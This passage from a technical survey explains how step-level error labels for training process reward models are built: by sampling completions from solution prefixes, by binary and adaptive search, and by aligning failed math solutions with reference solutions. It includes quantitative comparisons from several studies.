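MC(s) is the success rate of the prefix, and the length is in tokens. Luo and colleagues set α to 0.5, β to 0.9, L to 500 and c to 0.125. The first factor of Q is largest when most completions from the prefix succeed, and the second slightly lowers the score of long completions. The aim is to find wrong answers that the model should have avoided. Lightman's group had recommended showing human annotators convincing wrong solutions, and failures from prefixes that usually lead to the right answer are an automatically selected equivalent. The search therefore keeps branching from promising prefixes, much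 as a labeller would branch from a correct solution, but it finds its own starting points.

U stops the algorithm from returning to the same few prefixes. Suppose that after 16 searches the algorithm is choosing between two failed completions of 250 tokens each. The first comes from a prefix with a success rate of 7/8 that has already been searched three times, and the second comes from a prefix with a success rate of 1/8 that has not been searched. The first scores 0.87 + 0.125 = 0.995 and the second scores 0.52 + 0.5 = 1.02, so the algorithm picks the second even though its prefix has a lower success rate.

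Luo and colleagues say that the rule starts with rarely used prefixes and gradually shifts towards completions with a high Q. The formula does this only if the tree stops growing. The bonus for an unused prefix rises with the total number of searches, reaching 1.25 after 100, while Q cannot exceed 1. If searches keep adding new prefixes, the algorithm will eventually choose them ahead of the most promising old ones.

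The researchers ran the method on the 12,000 training problems of MATH. Beforehand, they sampled 32 solutions to each problem and dropped problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, because the counts for such problems give little information about the prefix.

### When success returns after zero

Binary search works only if the success counts are above zero before the first error and stay at zero from there on. Luo and colleagues state the equivalent assumption that the test gives no false positives or negatives. The error labels that Jia and colleagues attach to prefixes follow this pattern, but success counts can fall to zero and rise again. The next example is also invented, and its first error is at step 7.

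| Prefix ends with step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest count from here on | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The search tests step 4 first. No completion from there succeeds, so the search moves to the first half. Steps 2 and 3 both pass, so it returns step 4 as the first error. The dataset then marks step 4 as wrong although it is valid, and omits the real error at step 7 because the labels stop at step 4.

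Such a gap can arise in two ways. Step 4 may have a modest prefix value and, by chance, fewer successful completions in this sample than expected. Or it may start an unusual approach that the completer can't finish until step 5 has supplied the difficult part. Sampling more completions helps in the first case but not the second.

Testing the steps in order and stopping at the first zero would also return step 4. Binary search can be safer, however. If the false zero had been at step 2 or 3, binary search would have avoided it by testing only steps 4, 6 and 7. If all six valid prefixes have a value of 0.2, a labeller who tests them in order has a 67 per cent chance of hitting a false zero before reaching the error. With binary search the chance is 31 per cent, because it tests only two of the six, steps 4 and 6.

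A labeller who has counts for the later steps can use them to correct a false zero. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) replaces the success rate at each step with the highest rate at that step or any later one, as in the last row of the table, so the resulting curve never rises. It then picks the first step where this rate is 0.1 or lower, a threshold that still allows one success in 16. In the example, this gives step 7. This method requires the labeller to test later prefixes that an ordinary search would skip.

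Subhnil and colleagues applied this to long solutions by Qwen3, a family of open reasoning models, and sorted the wrong ones into three groups. In the largest group, the model almost never succeeded even when given only the problem. In the second, it could succeed from prefixes up to some step but not from later ones. In the smallest, it could succeed from every tested prefix. The counts of successful completions indicate a particular step only in the second group. In the other two, a binary search would still return the first step if every count is zero and the last step if none is. Luo's filter removes most problems of the first kind, and branching from a point where the completer sometimes succeeds rules out that case for the branch.

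They also tried a search that tested fewer prefixes on 818 wrong solutions of the second kind. It checked every second step and then halved the interval in which the curve fell below the threshold. It came within two steps of the reference position in 80.4 per cent of cases, using 6.6 prefixes per solution. But the search used the same stored success rates that had defined the reference positions, so the test included no new sampling noise. A guess based only on the length of the solution came within two steps about 45 per cent of the time. The reference position is also the step where success became unlikely, which may not be the first false step.

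In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a software-repair agent from many points in 47 of its failed attempts. The success rate rose again by more than sampling error could explain in only two of those attempts, which suggests that most false zeros come from sampling error. However, many of the estimates used eight completions, too few to detect a small recovery, and mathematical solutions may behave differently.

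### Spending completions where they are needed

Eight completions per prefix is too many for some prefixes and too few for others. A hard label needs only one success, so the completer can stop as soon as it gets one. If half the completions from a prefix succeed, this takes two completions on average. Further sampling is worthwhile after a run of failures, because wrongly labelling the prefix zero sends the search into the wrong half.

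Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, adapt the search to the difficulty of the problem in three ways:

- **Starting position.** In 22,000 wrong solutions, the first error tended to come earlier on harder problems. The search therefore starts a quarter of the solution's length before the midpoint on hard problems and a quarter after it on easy ones.
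- **Number of completions.** The completer starts with 16 attempts at the bare problem and continues until it has at least ten successes. The search then uses the same number for that problem's prefixes.
- **Threshold.** A step counts as wrong if the estimated success rate after it is at most half the rate from the bare problem. If five of eight completions succeed from the problem and two of eight after a step, the step fails this test, although an ordinary hard label would call it correct.

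They compared the cost of three searches on the same 800 wrong solutions, which had about ten steps on average:

| Search | Prefixes tested | Completions | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| Adaptive binary | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

The adaptive search generated 64 per cent fewer tokens than the step-by-step search, and ordinary binary search generated 45 per cent fewer. Moving the starting position reduced the number of tested prefixes by only 3 per cent. Nearly all of the adaptive search's further reduction in tokens came from using fewer completions per prefix. This comparison favours the adaptive search, because the other two used a fixed 48 completions per prefix. The adaptive search still needed about 28, over three times as many as OmegaPRM. These figures do not measure how often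 each search found the right step.

There is some evidence that the labels are better for training. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 35.5 on ProcessBench after training on these labels and 26.6 after training on Math-Shepherd's. The new dataset also used different problems, solution writers and completers, so the improvement doesn't come from the search alone.

A different approach is to decide separately for each prefix when to stop. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, call theirs Adaptive Monte Carlo Search. It begins with six completions and sorts them into three groups by their length and by how probable the model found their text. For each group, it calculates a confidence interval for the success rate, and it keeps sampling until the combined uncertainty is at most 0.1 or the total reaches 32. The final estimate weights each group's success rate by its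 share of the completions:

Σ (nⱼ / n) × (Sⱼ / nⱼ) = Σ Sⱼ / n

Here *nⱼ* and *Sⱼ* are the numbers of completions and successes in group *j*, and *n* is the total number of completions. The group sizes cancel, leaving the ordinary soft label, so grouping affects only how long sampling continues.

Prefixes with an estimated value between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 completions on average, those below 0.2 received 6.9, and those above 0.8 received 7.1. Ma and colleagues contrast this with a fixed budget of 16, which they attribute to OmegaPRM and Math-Shepherd, but both used eight. Compared with a budget of eight, the method mainly moves completions from clear cases to uncertain ones and saves few or none overall.

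This distribution suits soft labels, where an estimate near one half is the least precise, but not the search for a first error, which requires telling a value of zero from a small positive one. The method tends to stop sampling after about seven failures in a row, which are still compatible with a success rate of 35 per cent.

Ma and colleagues also changed the rule for selecting completions from the tree. After *t* rounds, the score is

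(1 − w) × Q + w × U, with w = exp(−t / T)

where *T* sets how fast the weight *w* shrinks. The bonus for unused prefixes now fades as the search goes on, which OmegaPRM's formula doesn't guarantee.

The measured gains of the resulting PRM range from clear to negligible. When it guided GLM-4-9B, a small open model, in a beam search (which keeps the few best partial solutions at every step), average accuracy over four test sets was 32.2 per cent, compared with 30.1 per cent for a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K and 28.5 per cent for the Math-Shepherd PRM. With Llama-3.2-3B and a tree search, it scored 23.8 per cent and the PRM800K model 23.7. The paper lists one of the four test sets, MATH500 (500 problems selected from MATH), as a source of the PRM's training problems, so that part of the average may be inflated. The PRMs were also trained on different data, so these comparisons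 don't isolate the effect of adaptive sampling.

Shen and colleagues use extra completions to confirm the result. They run eight completions at each of several widely spaced points, halve the intervals with the largest drops in success, and then raise the two points around the largest drop to 32 completions each. They tested this by simulating the procedure repeatedly on success curves fitted to their measurements. With 276 completions per attempt, it found the exact step with the largest drop in 28 per cent of simulations and came within three steps in 47 per cent. Without the confirmation stage, it used 147 completions and found the exact step in 16 per cent. The agent's attempts were around 60 steps long, and their chance of success often fell gradually, which makes a single decisive step harder to find than in a short solution with one clear mistake.

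A similar check takes little compute for a mathematical branch. Once the search has picked a step, the labeller can sample 24 more completions after it, in addition to the eight that failed. If the true prefix value is 0.2, the chance that all 24 also fail is about 0.5 per cent, so the check would almost certainly detect a false zero caused by bad luck, but a valid step that the completer can't continue from would still be labelled as the error.

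## Locating the error by comparing the branch with the correct solution

A second way to find the first error is to line up the branch with the correct solution and look for the first step that disagrees. This uses the correct solution's steps, whereas testing prefixes with completions uses only its final answer. In the tank problem, the correct solution has a net rate of 10 litres a minute where branch A has 20, and a labeller can see this without sampling anything. The labeller has to decide which steps to compare, and whether a disagreement is a mistake or just a different way of solving the problem.

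### Lining up the steps

Comparing the steps in order works for branch A, but it fails when one solution splits a calculation over two lines or skips a line. Khalifa and colleagues therefore match the steps by meaning before comparing them. They use a language model, ROSCOE, to turn each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. ROSCOE was trained on multi-step solutions, with deliberately damaged versions as counterexamples. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar the steps are, with 1 as the maximum.

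The Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to align protein sequences, then finds the cheapest way to pair the steps without changing their order. Let L(i, j) be the lowest cost of aligning the first *i* steps of the failed solution with the first *j* steps of the reference. The algorithm fills in a table of these costs, taking the smallest of three options for each cell:

- L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1 − similarity(i, j), if it pairs the two steps
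- L(i − 1, j) + c, if it leaves the failed solution's step without a partner
- L(i, j − 1) + c, if it leaves the reference step without a partner

Here *c* is a fixed gap penalty. If the similarity of two steps reaches a set threshold, the algorithm pairs them with no penalty. Once the table is full, the algorithm finds the alignment by tracing the path with the lowest total penalty back from the last cell to the first.

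Suppose the third steps of branch A and the correct solution have a similarity of 0.8, below the threshold, and the gap penalty is 0.5. Pairing them adds a penalty of 0.2 and leaving both unpaired adds 1, so the algorithm pairs them. Steps can be paired without agreeing. "15 + 5 = 20" and "15 − 5 = 10" are close in meaning because both calculate the rate, which is why they are worth comparing.

### From an alignment to a matched pair

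The complete labelling method has four stages:

1. Sample solutions to the problem and keep those with wrong answers.
2. Align each one with the reference solution. Drop it if the total cost is above 2.0 (6.0 for one of the six tasks), to remove low-quality samples.
3. Go through the alignment from the beginning and build up a prefix of steps presumed correct, using the rules in the table below.
4. Stop at the first pair of steps that disagree, so that no step after the error gets into the prefix.

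| Case | What the method does |
|---|---|
| Missing: a reference step has no partner | adds the reference step to the prefix |
| Extra: a sampled step has no partner | records it as a wrong next step, with the next reference step as the correct one |
| Comparable, same value after the equals sign | adds the sampled step to the prefix |
| Comparable, different values | records the sampled step as wrong and its partner as correct, then stops |

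Two of the six tasks involve no arithmetic. For these, the method uses a model trained to recognise whether one sentence implies another, instead of comparing values.

The algorithm pairs each step of branch A with the reference step of the same number. The first two pairs agree, at 150 and 90, and go into the prefix. The values in the third pair differ, at 20 and 10, so the algorithm outputs these two steps as a matched pair and stops.

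Khalifa and colleagues compared the full alignment with naive alignment by step number, which can only use samples with as many steps as the reference. They trained a discriminator on each set of labels and used it to guide a small model, FLAN-T5-Large. Accuracy with the full alignment was 2.2 percentage points higher on GSM8K and 5.9 points higher on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems. (A figure caption in the paper gives 1.9 for GSM8K.) Part of the gain may come from the larger number of training examples that the full alignment can use.

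The alignments are often wrong. Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, used a slightly different version of the same algorithm to help a tutoring program respond to mistakes. They compared its output with 30 alignments made by people. With ROSCOE embeddings, it aligned 61.4 per cent of steps correctly. Matching steps only by their numerical results gave 51.9 per cent, and random costs gave 43.6 per cent. The random figure is probably this high because the fixed order leaves few options in a short solution. Thirty examples are too few for a precise estimate, but a method that mispairs over a third of the steps will compare many unrelated values.

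### Valid steps that match nothing

Even a perfect alignment doesn't distinguish a mistake from a harmless difference. If branch A opened with "the tank holds 240 litres", that line would match no step in the reference, and the method would record it as wrong, as it does every extra step.

Branch B calculates the net rate before the remaining volume, and the algorithm can't swap the two steps back. If it pairs the steps in the order they come, it compares 10 with 90 and stops at step 2, even though that step is valid. If it leaves gaps, it can pair one of the two steps with the right partner, but the other becomes an extra step and gets the label "wrong". The method then carries on and also finds the real error at step 5, where it compares 9 minutes with 19. So in this better case the dataset gets one good pair and one bad one.

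A different route to the answer causes the most trouble. Let *t* be the total filling time in minutes. The tap runs for *t* minutes and the leak for *t* − 10, so 15*t* − 5(*t* − 10) = 240, which gives the right answer, 19. Branch C takes this route but makes a sign slip when it removes the brackets:

| Step | Branch C | The same route without the slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15t − 5(t − 10) = 240 | same |
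| 2 | 15t − 5t − 50 = 240 (first error) | 15t − 5t + 50 = 240 |
| 3 | 10t = 290 | 10t = 190 |
| 4 | t = 29 | t = 19 |

The values after the equals signs in branch C are 240, 240, 290 and 29. The correct solution has 150, 90, 10, 9 and 19. None of these values match, so the method labels step 1 as the first error however the algorithm aligns the steps. A discriminator trained on this pair learns to prefer "15 × 10 = 150" to a correct equation, and gets no training on the sign error. The cost limit excludes some of these cases, but not reliably. If branch C has four pairs with a similarity of 0.7 and one gap at a cost of 0.5, the total cost is 1.7 and the sample is kept.

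A completion test labels branch C correctly if the completer can solve the equation. Some completions from step 1 then reach 19, while those from step 2 fail unless the completer corrects the error.

A wrong step can also produce the same value as the reference solution. For example, if a solution divides 150 by 15 and labels the result, 10, as the net rate, the value matches the reference but the reasoning is wrong.

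Branching from the middle of a correct solution, which Khalifa and colleagues did not do, reduces these problems. A branch from step 3 of the tank solution already has the remaining volume and the net rate, so there are few ways to continue. The shared steps are also already aligned, so the labeller only has to compare the rest.

How far a labeller should let a branch depart from the correct solution depends on the task. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) describes a strict rule for agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. Its prompt compares the agent's actions with an expert's and defines the first deviation as the error. This makes sense if the expert's sequence is the only acceptable one, but it would mark a valid step as the error in both branch B and branch C. For competition proofs, *RefGrader* (2025) accepts an alternative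 main step if it is completely justified, the steps after it remain valid, and it doesn't contradict key facts in the reference. Comparing numbers isn't enough to check those conditions.

### Letting a language model compare

A language model can compare the failed branch with the correct solution and identify where the branch goes wrong. The correct solution helps because models tend to grade too leniently without one. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a grader based on OpenAI's o3 model gave too high a score in over 60 per cent of cases when it had neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme.

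But a reference solution helps less than one might expect when it uses a different approach from the failed solution. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models for the first wrong step in failed solutions, including 2,077 from PRM800K. They tested each model without a reference, with the dataset's own reference, and with a reference that the model had first rewritten to follow the failed solution's approach, changing only what was necessary. The table shows, for four of the models, the percentage of PRM800K solutions in which the model identified the exact step.

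| Model | No reference | Dataset's reference | Rewritten reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

Random guessing scored 9.5 per cent. The failed solutions had a median of 12 steps and the references a median of 3, so many steps had no obvious counterpart in the reference. The models date from 2024 and current ones would do better, but the effect of the rewriting is still informative. The third column of the branch C table is a rewritten reference. It agrees with branch C at step 1 and differs at step 2, where branch C has the wrong sign, so the alternative route no longer interferes with the comparison.

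However, the rewritten solution must be correct. In a manual check of 90 rewritten solutions, most models' versions were correct over 93 per cent of the time, but those by Qwen2.5-72B-Math were correct only 69.6 per cent of the time. This model often left the first error in place and added false steps later to reach the known answer. Because the first error then appears in both solutions, comparing them does not reveal it, which explains why rewriting made this model worse at locating errors. The model made these mistakes even though it solved 87 per cent of the PRM800K problems by itself, more than any of the other models.

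The reference can also come from another model. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected solutions from seven models and gave the critic, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a randomly chosen correct one for each failed one. The critic analysed the ideas in the correct solution, then judged the failed one step by step, stopping at the first error. It then wrote a correction that kept the original approach up to that point. The same model checked the correction without seeing the reference, and the researchers discarded the whole critique if this check found a mistake. The critic also compared correct solutions with other correct ones, which provided examples of differences that are not errors.

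About half of the 665,000 critiques passed, with pass rates ranging from 91.8 per cent on GSM8K to 27.1 per cent on Olympiad problems. The check removes critiques that approve every step and then reject the final answer. It can't guarantee that a critique locates the error correctly, because a critic could blame a valid step, replace it with another valid one and still reach a sound correction.

A reference solution written by a model may contain a mistake. In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the teacher model judge reasoning against its own solution only if that solution reaches the known answer. They also instruct the teacher to accept other valid strategies. When they deliberately supplied a wrong reference, the strongest teacher placed the error an average of 2.1 sentences from where humans marked it, up from 1.2.

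### Matching one step to several

Khalifa and colleagues compare each step with at most one reference step. Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025), in *SPARE*, drop this restriction and have a language model align and judge all the steps of a solution in a single pass. The model receives the question, the reference and the failed solution, with numbered sentences or steps, together with grading instructions and five worked examples. For each step it writes:

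- an explanation of its verdict
- the question sentences that the verdict relies on
- any other steps of the same solution needed to judge this one
- the matching reference steps, of which there may be none, one or several
- the types of error, if any
- a label, correct or incorrect

In the researchers' example, Jake has 10 candies, gives away 4 and buys 6. The reference calculates 10 − 4 = 6 and then 6 + 6 = 12, while the solution under review writes 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 in a single step. Pairing this step with only the first line of the reference would mean comparing 12 with 6 and marking the step wrong. SPARE can match the step to both lines, and it can also match several short steps to one long reference step. About 20 per cent of the steps the researchers labelled by hand needed more than one match.

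SPARE labels every step, including those after the first error. On branch A, a good grader would mark step 3 as a misunderstanding and steps 4 and 5 as "propagation", the category for mistakes carried forward. Anyone who wants only the first error can take the first step labelled incorrect.

Rizvi and colleagues say that their method doesn't penalise valid alternative routes, but the grading instructions for MATH are less clear. The instructions count a step as incorrect if it "doesn't match or is factually incorrect" given the reference and the question, and they list "no step match" as an error type. However, they also tell the grader to consult the question when a step has no counterpart in the reference, and the definition of "no step match" excludes steps that follow from the question. In the paper's sample output, the grader approves a step that has no match in the reference.

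A careful grader could therefore handle branch C by justifying the equation in step 1 from the question, judging step 2 against step 1, and recording the sign slip as a "transformation" error. In practice, this depends on the grader's mathematical ability, because it has to check the steps itself when the reference doesn't include the route. The researchers used Llama-3 8B, a small model, and their manual checks distinguish single from multiple matches but don't test alternative routes separately.

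Their examples of failures show that the grader can make mistakes even when the reference solution is clear. One problem asks for the 100th decimal digit of 6/7. In the reference solution, the repeating digits are 857142 and the answer is the fourth, 1. The solution under review used the sixth digit instead and misread it as 0 when it is 2, but the grader approved the step. In another case, the grader stopped after three of five steps. Overall, the grader's labels agreed with human labels about as often as labels from completions did.

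### When to compare and when to sample completions

Comparison is the better choice when a reliable written solution exists and there are few ways to reach the answer, as with short arithmetic problems or branches that start late. It also suits a developer with little computing power, because aligning embeddings requires no text generation once the failed solutions exist. On MATH, SPARE used an average of 4,591 tokens and took 15.5 seconds, compared with 10,569 tokens and 40.5 seconds for sampling completions after every step. A binary search would narrow this gap. If it saved 45 per cent of the tokens, as it did for Sun and colleagues on other data, completions would use about 1.3 times as many tokens as SPARE.

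Comparison is also useful on very hard problems, where completions fail from every prefix and their success counts therefore can't locate the error. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had failed in all of 128 attempts. They had the model compare its failed solution with a written reference, identify the first wrong step and propose a replacement. Continuing from just before the identified step solved 31 of the problems at least once, and continuing from just after it solved 29, so completions could hardly have located the error. With the replacement step in place, the model solved 80. When it had to find and replace the error without a reference, it solved 47.

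This shows that the reference made the replacements more useful, but it doesn't show that the named steps were the first errors. A replacement can introduce an idea from the reference even if the step it replaces was valid. Yang and colleagues removed replacements that contained the final answer, but those they kept can still contain strong hints.

For problems with many routes, completions are safer than comparison because they don't depend on the reference's approach. A developer can also combine the two methods, using the comparison to find a candidate error and the completer to test the prefix that ends with that step. In branch C, the candidate from alignment is step 1, and a single successful completion from there is a strong sign that the label is wrong. The developer can then search the later steps or drop the example. If all completions fail, it also helps to test the prefix one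 step earlier. If completions from that prefix succeed, the results support the label. If they fail too, the comparison is the only evidence for it.

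## How the labels go wrong and how to clean them

Sampling completions and comparing a branch with a correct solution both produce some wrong labels. A *false alarm* is a valid step labelled wrong, and a *missed error* is a wrong step labelled correct. Matching steps by their numbers mostly causes false alarms, while sampling completions causes both kinds of mistake. Labels from completions depend only on how often the completer succeeds, so a developer can calculate how likely each kind of mistake is.

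### Where wrong labels come from

A completion counts as a success if its final answer is right, even if its steps are not. Branch A of the tank problem wrongly puts the rate at 20 litres a minute, which gives 4.5 more minutes. If a completion then doubles that time "because of the leak", it gets 9 minutes and the right total of 19. The false step passes the test because the two mistakes cancel out.

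A completer can also reach the right answer by guessing. If a question has four options and the completer picks one at random, at least one of eight completions will be right 90 per cent of the time, whatever the prefix contains. *SELF-EXPLORE* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) therefore claims that a right answer implies sound reasoning only for problems with many possible answers. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites multiple-choice questions as open ones before labelling, to discourage guessing.

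Perhaps more often, a capable completer corrects the mistake. In an example from *Athena*, two perfect squares differ by 133 and the task is to find their smallest possible sum. The prefix wrongly factorises 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues with these factors and gets a fraction. A strong one finds that they don't give whole numbers, uses 19 × 7 instead, and reaches the right answer, 205, which makes the false factorisation look correct.

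False alarms have two main causes. The completer may be too weak to finish from a valid prefix, or a valid step may make the rest of the problem harder. In the tank problem, a solver could write "let *x* be the share of the tank that fills while it leaks". This step is valid and can lead to 19 minutes, but a completer that easily finishes from the ordinary step 2 may get the fractions wrong every time. A stronger completer helps in both cases, although it will probably still succeed less often from the awkward step than from a simple one.

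*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how these causes shift the located error. It compared experts' labels for the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench with labels from four completers, using eight completions per step. Labels that came too early were concentrated on problems that the completer rarely solved. Labels that came too late depended more on the model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they were concentrated on problems it usually solved, where it could repair mistakes. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, they were spread more evenly. On problems that a completer usually solved, misplaced errors tended to be late, and small displacements were more common than large ones.

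### The trade-off in the hard label

Suppose a valid prefix has a value of *v*. Its hard label is a false alarm if all *K* completions fail:

false alarm = (1 − v)^K

Now suppose the prefix contains a real error, and the completer still reaches the right answer with probability *r*, by repair, luck or a second mistake. The label misses the error if at least one completion succeeds:

missed error = 1 − (1 − r)^K

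The table gives both chances in per cent.

| Completions | False alarm, v = 0.2 | False alarm, v = 0.05 | Missed error, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 81 | 19 |
| 8 | 17 | 66 | 34 |
| 16 | 3 | 44 | 56 |
| 32 | 0.1 | 19 | 81 |

More completions therefore mean fewer false alarms but more missed errors. The last two columns add up to 100 in every row. If the completer is as likely to succeed after a false step as after a valid one, the label gives no information about whether the step is valid, regardless of the number of completions.

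When *v* is larger than *r*, there is a best number of completions. If valid and wrong steps are equally common, the total error is lowest at

K = ln[ln(1 − r) / ln(1 − v)] / ln[(1 − v) / (1 − r)]

For *v* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.05, this gives a best number of about 8.5 completions, and the label is wrong for a quarter of the steps. If the completer recovers from only 1 per cent of errors, the best number rises to about 14 and the label is wrong for 9 per cent of the steps. Valid steps usually outnumber wrong ones, so false alarms account for more of the errors and the best number is higher.

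Shao and colleagues saw this pattern when they checked *Math-Shepherd*'s labels by hand. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer, the accuracy of hard labels reached 86 per cent at four completions and then fell as they added more, which they attributed to missed errors. They also write that label quality rises with the number of completions. This was true of their soft labels, which moved closer to the human judgements, but not of their hard labels.

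The ordinary rule accepts a step if at least one completion succeeds, which keeps false alarms low but misses many errors. Suppose completions succeed with probability *v* = 0.5 from a valid prefix and *r* = 0.05 from an invalid one. With 16 completions, the ordinary rule rejects almost no valid steps but misses 56 per cent of errors. Requiring three successes reduces the misses to 4 per cent and rejects only 0.2 per cent of valid steps. But if *v* is 0.2, the stricter rule rejects 35 per cent of valid steps. A higher threshold therefore works only if completions usually succeed much more often from valid prefixes than from invalid ones.

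### How one wrong test misplaces the error

A false alarm sends a binary search to a position that is too early, a missed error sends it to one that is too late, and no later test can correct this. If each of the four tests for a 16-step solution is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong turn is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34 per cent

Finding the right step 95 per cent of the time would require each test to be wrong no more than 1.3 per cent of the time. In practice, the share of misplaced errors is somewhat lower than the formula gives, because the tests aren't independent. A completer that does poorly on a problem tends to fail from several prefixes of the same solution, which concentrates the mistakes in fewer solutions.

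### Does the number of completions affect training?

Hwang and colleagues tested whether the number of completions sampled per step affects a model trained on the labels. They used Mistral-7B to sample completions after each step of its own wrong solutions, labelled the first step with no successful completions as the error, and discarded solutions where every step had at least one. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer a successful completion of the steps before the error over the erroneous step itself. They repeated this with four different numbers of completions.

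| Completions per step | Average position of the located error, MATH | Final accuracy, GSM8K (per cent) | Final accuracy, MATH (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | step 1.86 | 70.96 | 17.48 |
| 8 | step 2.19 | 69.90 | 17.40 |
| 16 | step 2.61 | 70.81 | 17.44 |
| 32 | step 3.13 | 70.05 | 17.10 |

The located error moved more than a step later on average, but final accuracy hardly changed. The standard error from test set size alone is about 1.3 percentage points for GSM8K and 0.5 for MATH, so the differences in accuracy could be noise.

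Four completions per step therefore seem to work about as well as 32 for training a solver like this one, and they require an eighth as much sampling. This doesn't show that the labels were accurate with four completions or any other number, because the paper compares the settings by final accuracy and not by agreement with human labels. Where the labels from two settings differ on which step is the first wrong one, at least one label is wrong.

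The error's location may matter so little here partly because the preferred text is always a completion with the right answer, wherever the error is placed. Hwang and colleagues also suggest that a valid step from which the model usually fails may be worth avoiding, so labelling it as wrong can still help that model. Neither reason applies to a PRM used to identify the wrong step. The experiment didn't train a PRM, and one that learns from errors placed a step too late will score false steps as correct.

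### How often the labels agree with people

The following table shows how often hard labels from completions matched human labels for individual steps.

| Study | Completer | Human-labelled sample | Agreement (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | LLaMA2-70B | 160 steps, GSM8K | 86 |
| Shao and colleagues | LLaMA2-13B | 160 steps, GSM8K | 85.0 |
| Rizvi and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | 30 solutions, GSM8K | 87.3 |
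| Rizvi and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | 56 solutions, MATH | 76.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 50 problems, PRM800K | 78.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | 50 problems, PRM800K | 83.4 |
| Xie and colleagues | seven Qwen2.5 models | part of the PRM800K test set | 61.0 to 66.5 |

The samples are small. With 160 steps, a measured rate of 86 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 81 to 91 per cent, and the range is wider if the steps come from only a few solutions. The results on GSM8K agree well with each other, but agreement is lower on the harder MATH problems.

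The agreement rates in the two studies that used PRM800K differ by more than chance can explain. The studies may have selected different mixtures of valid and wrong steps, which strongly affects agreement. According to *Athena*, annotators labelled 76 per cent of the steps in the whole dataset good, 12 per cent neutral and 12 per cent bad. A labeller who called every step correct would agree with people 76 per cent of the time if neutral steps count as wrong, and 88 per cent if they count as correct. The 50 problems may have had a different mixture, but 78.2 per cent agreement is not obviously better than calling every step correct.

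Overall agreement also doesn't show which kind of mistake is more common. When Rizvi and colleagues measured valid and wrong steps separately, labelling by completions caught over 80 per cent of the wrong steps, and over 80 per cent of the steps it approved were valid. It was worse at recognising valid steps, so most of its mistakes were false alarms. SPARE, in which a language model compares each step with a reference solution, approved over 80 per cent of the valid steps, and over 80 per cent of the steps it rejected were wrong, but it missed more of the wrong steps. Rizvi and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but didn't test this. The simplest combination would keep a step only if both methods give it the same label.

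### Choosing problems and solutions

The easiest fix is to leave out problems whose labels are likely to be bad. Luo and colleagues dropped those that their model always or never solved. Ding and colleagues found a reason to treat these two groups differently, which is that false alarms are concentrated on problems the completer rarely solves, while the problems it usually solves have the cleanest labels overall. Failures on easy problems are rare, but they are worth labelling when they occur.

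A model samples 64 or 128 solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems, and the share with right answers is its solve rate for that problem. The method tests the steps of wrong solutions only if the problem's solve rate is above a set minimum. It doesn't test right-answer solutions to these problems, and treats all their steps as valid. This saves 80 completions for every ten-step solution, but any false steps in those solutions stay in the dataset labelled valid.

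Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, select individual solutions instead. They worked with a public dataset of 565,000 solutions to problems with images, which has 16 completions for each of 3.17 million steps. Only 3.6 per cent of the steps have a label of wrong, and fewer than 8 per cent of the solutions contain both correct and wrong labels. They scored each solution by

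(p × (1 − p) + 0.05) × R

where *p* is the share of steps labelled correct and *R* is the average success rate of those steps. The first factor favours solutions with both kinds of label, and the second favours those whose correct labels rest on many successes. With the counts invented earlier for branch B, *p* is 0.8 and *R* is 0.84, so the score is 0.18. A solution with no wrong steps and an *R* of 0.95 scores 0.05. If branch B's correct steps had an average success rate of only 0.2, its score would fall to 0.04.

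They trained PRMs on the highest-scoring solutions and tested them on VisualProcessBench, a set of solutions with human labels on every step. They measured F1, which combines the share of steps of a given kind that a model finds with how often it is right when it names one. InternVL2.5-8B, an open model that reads images, scored 65.5 when trained on the best tenth of the data, 65.1 when trained on the full dataset, and 62.9 when trained on a random tenth. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.6 with the best tenth and 65.6 with the full dataset, and needed a quarter of the data to match the full result.

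A quarter of the data chosen only by *R* scored 62.8 with InternVL2.5-8B, slightly below the 63.4 for a random quarter. The solutions with the highest success rates are mostly easy ones without errors, so a filter that removes every doubtful label can also remove most of the examples a PRM needs to learn to recognize mistakes. Leaving out hard problems carries a similar risk, because the PRM is then not trained on the problems where solvers fail most.

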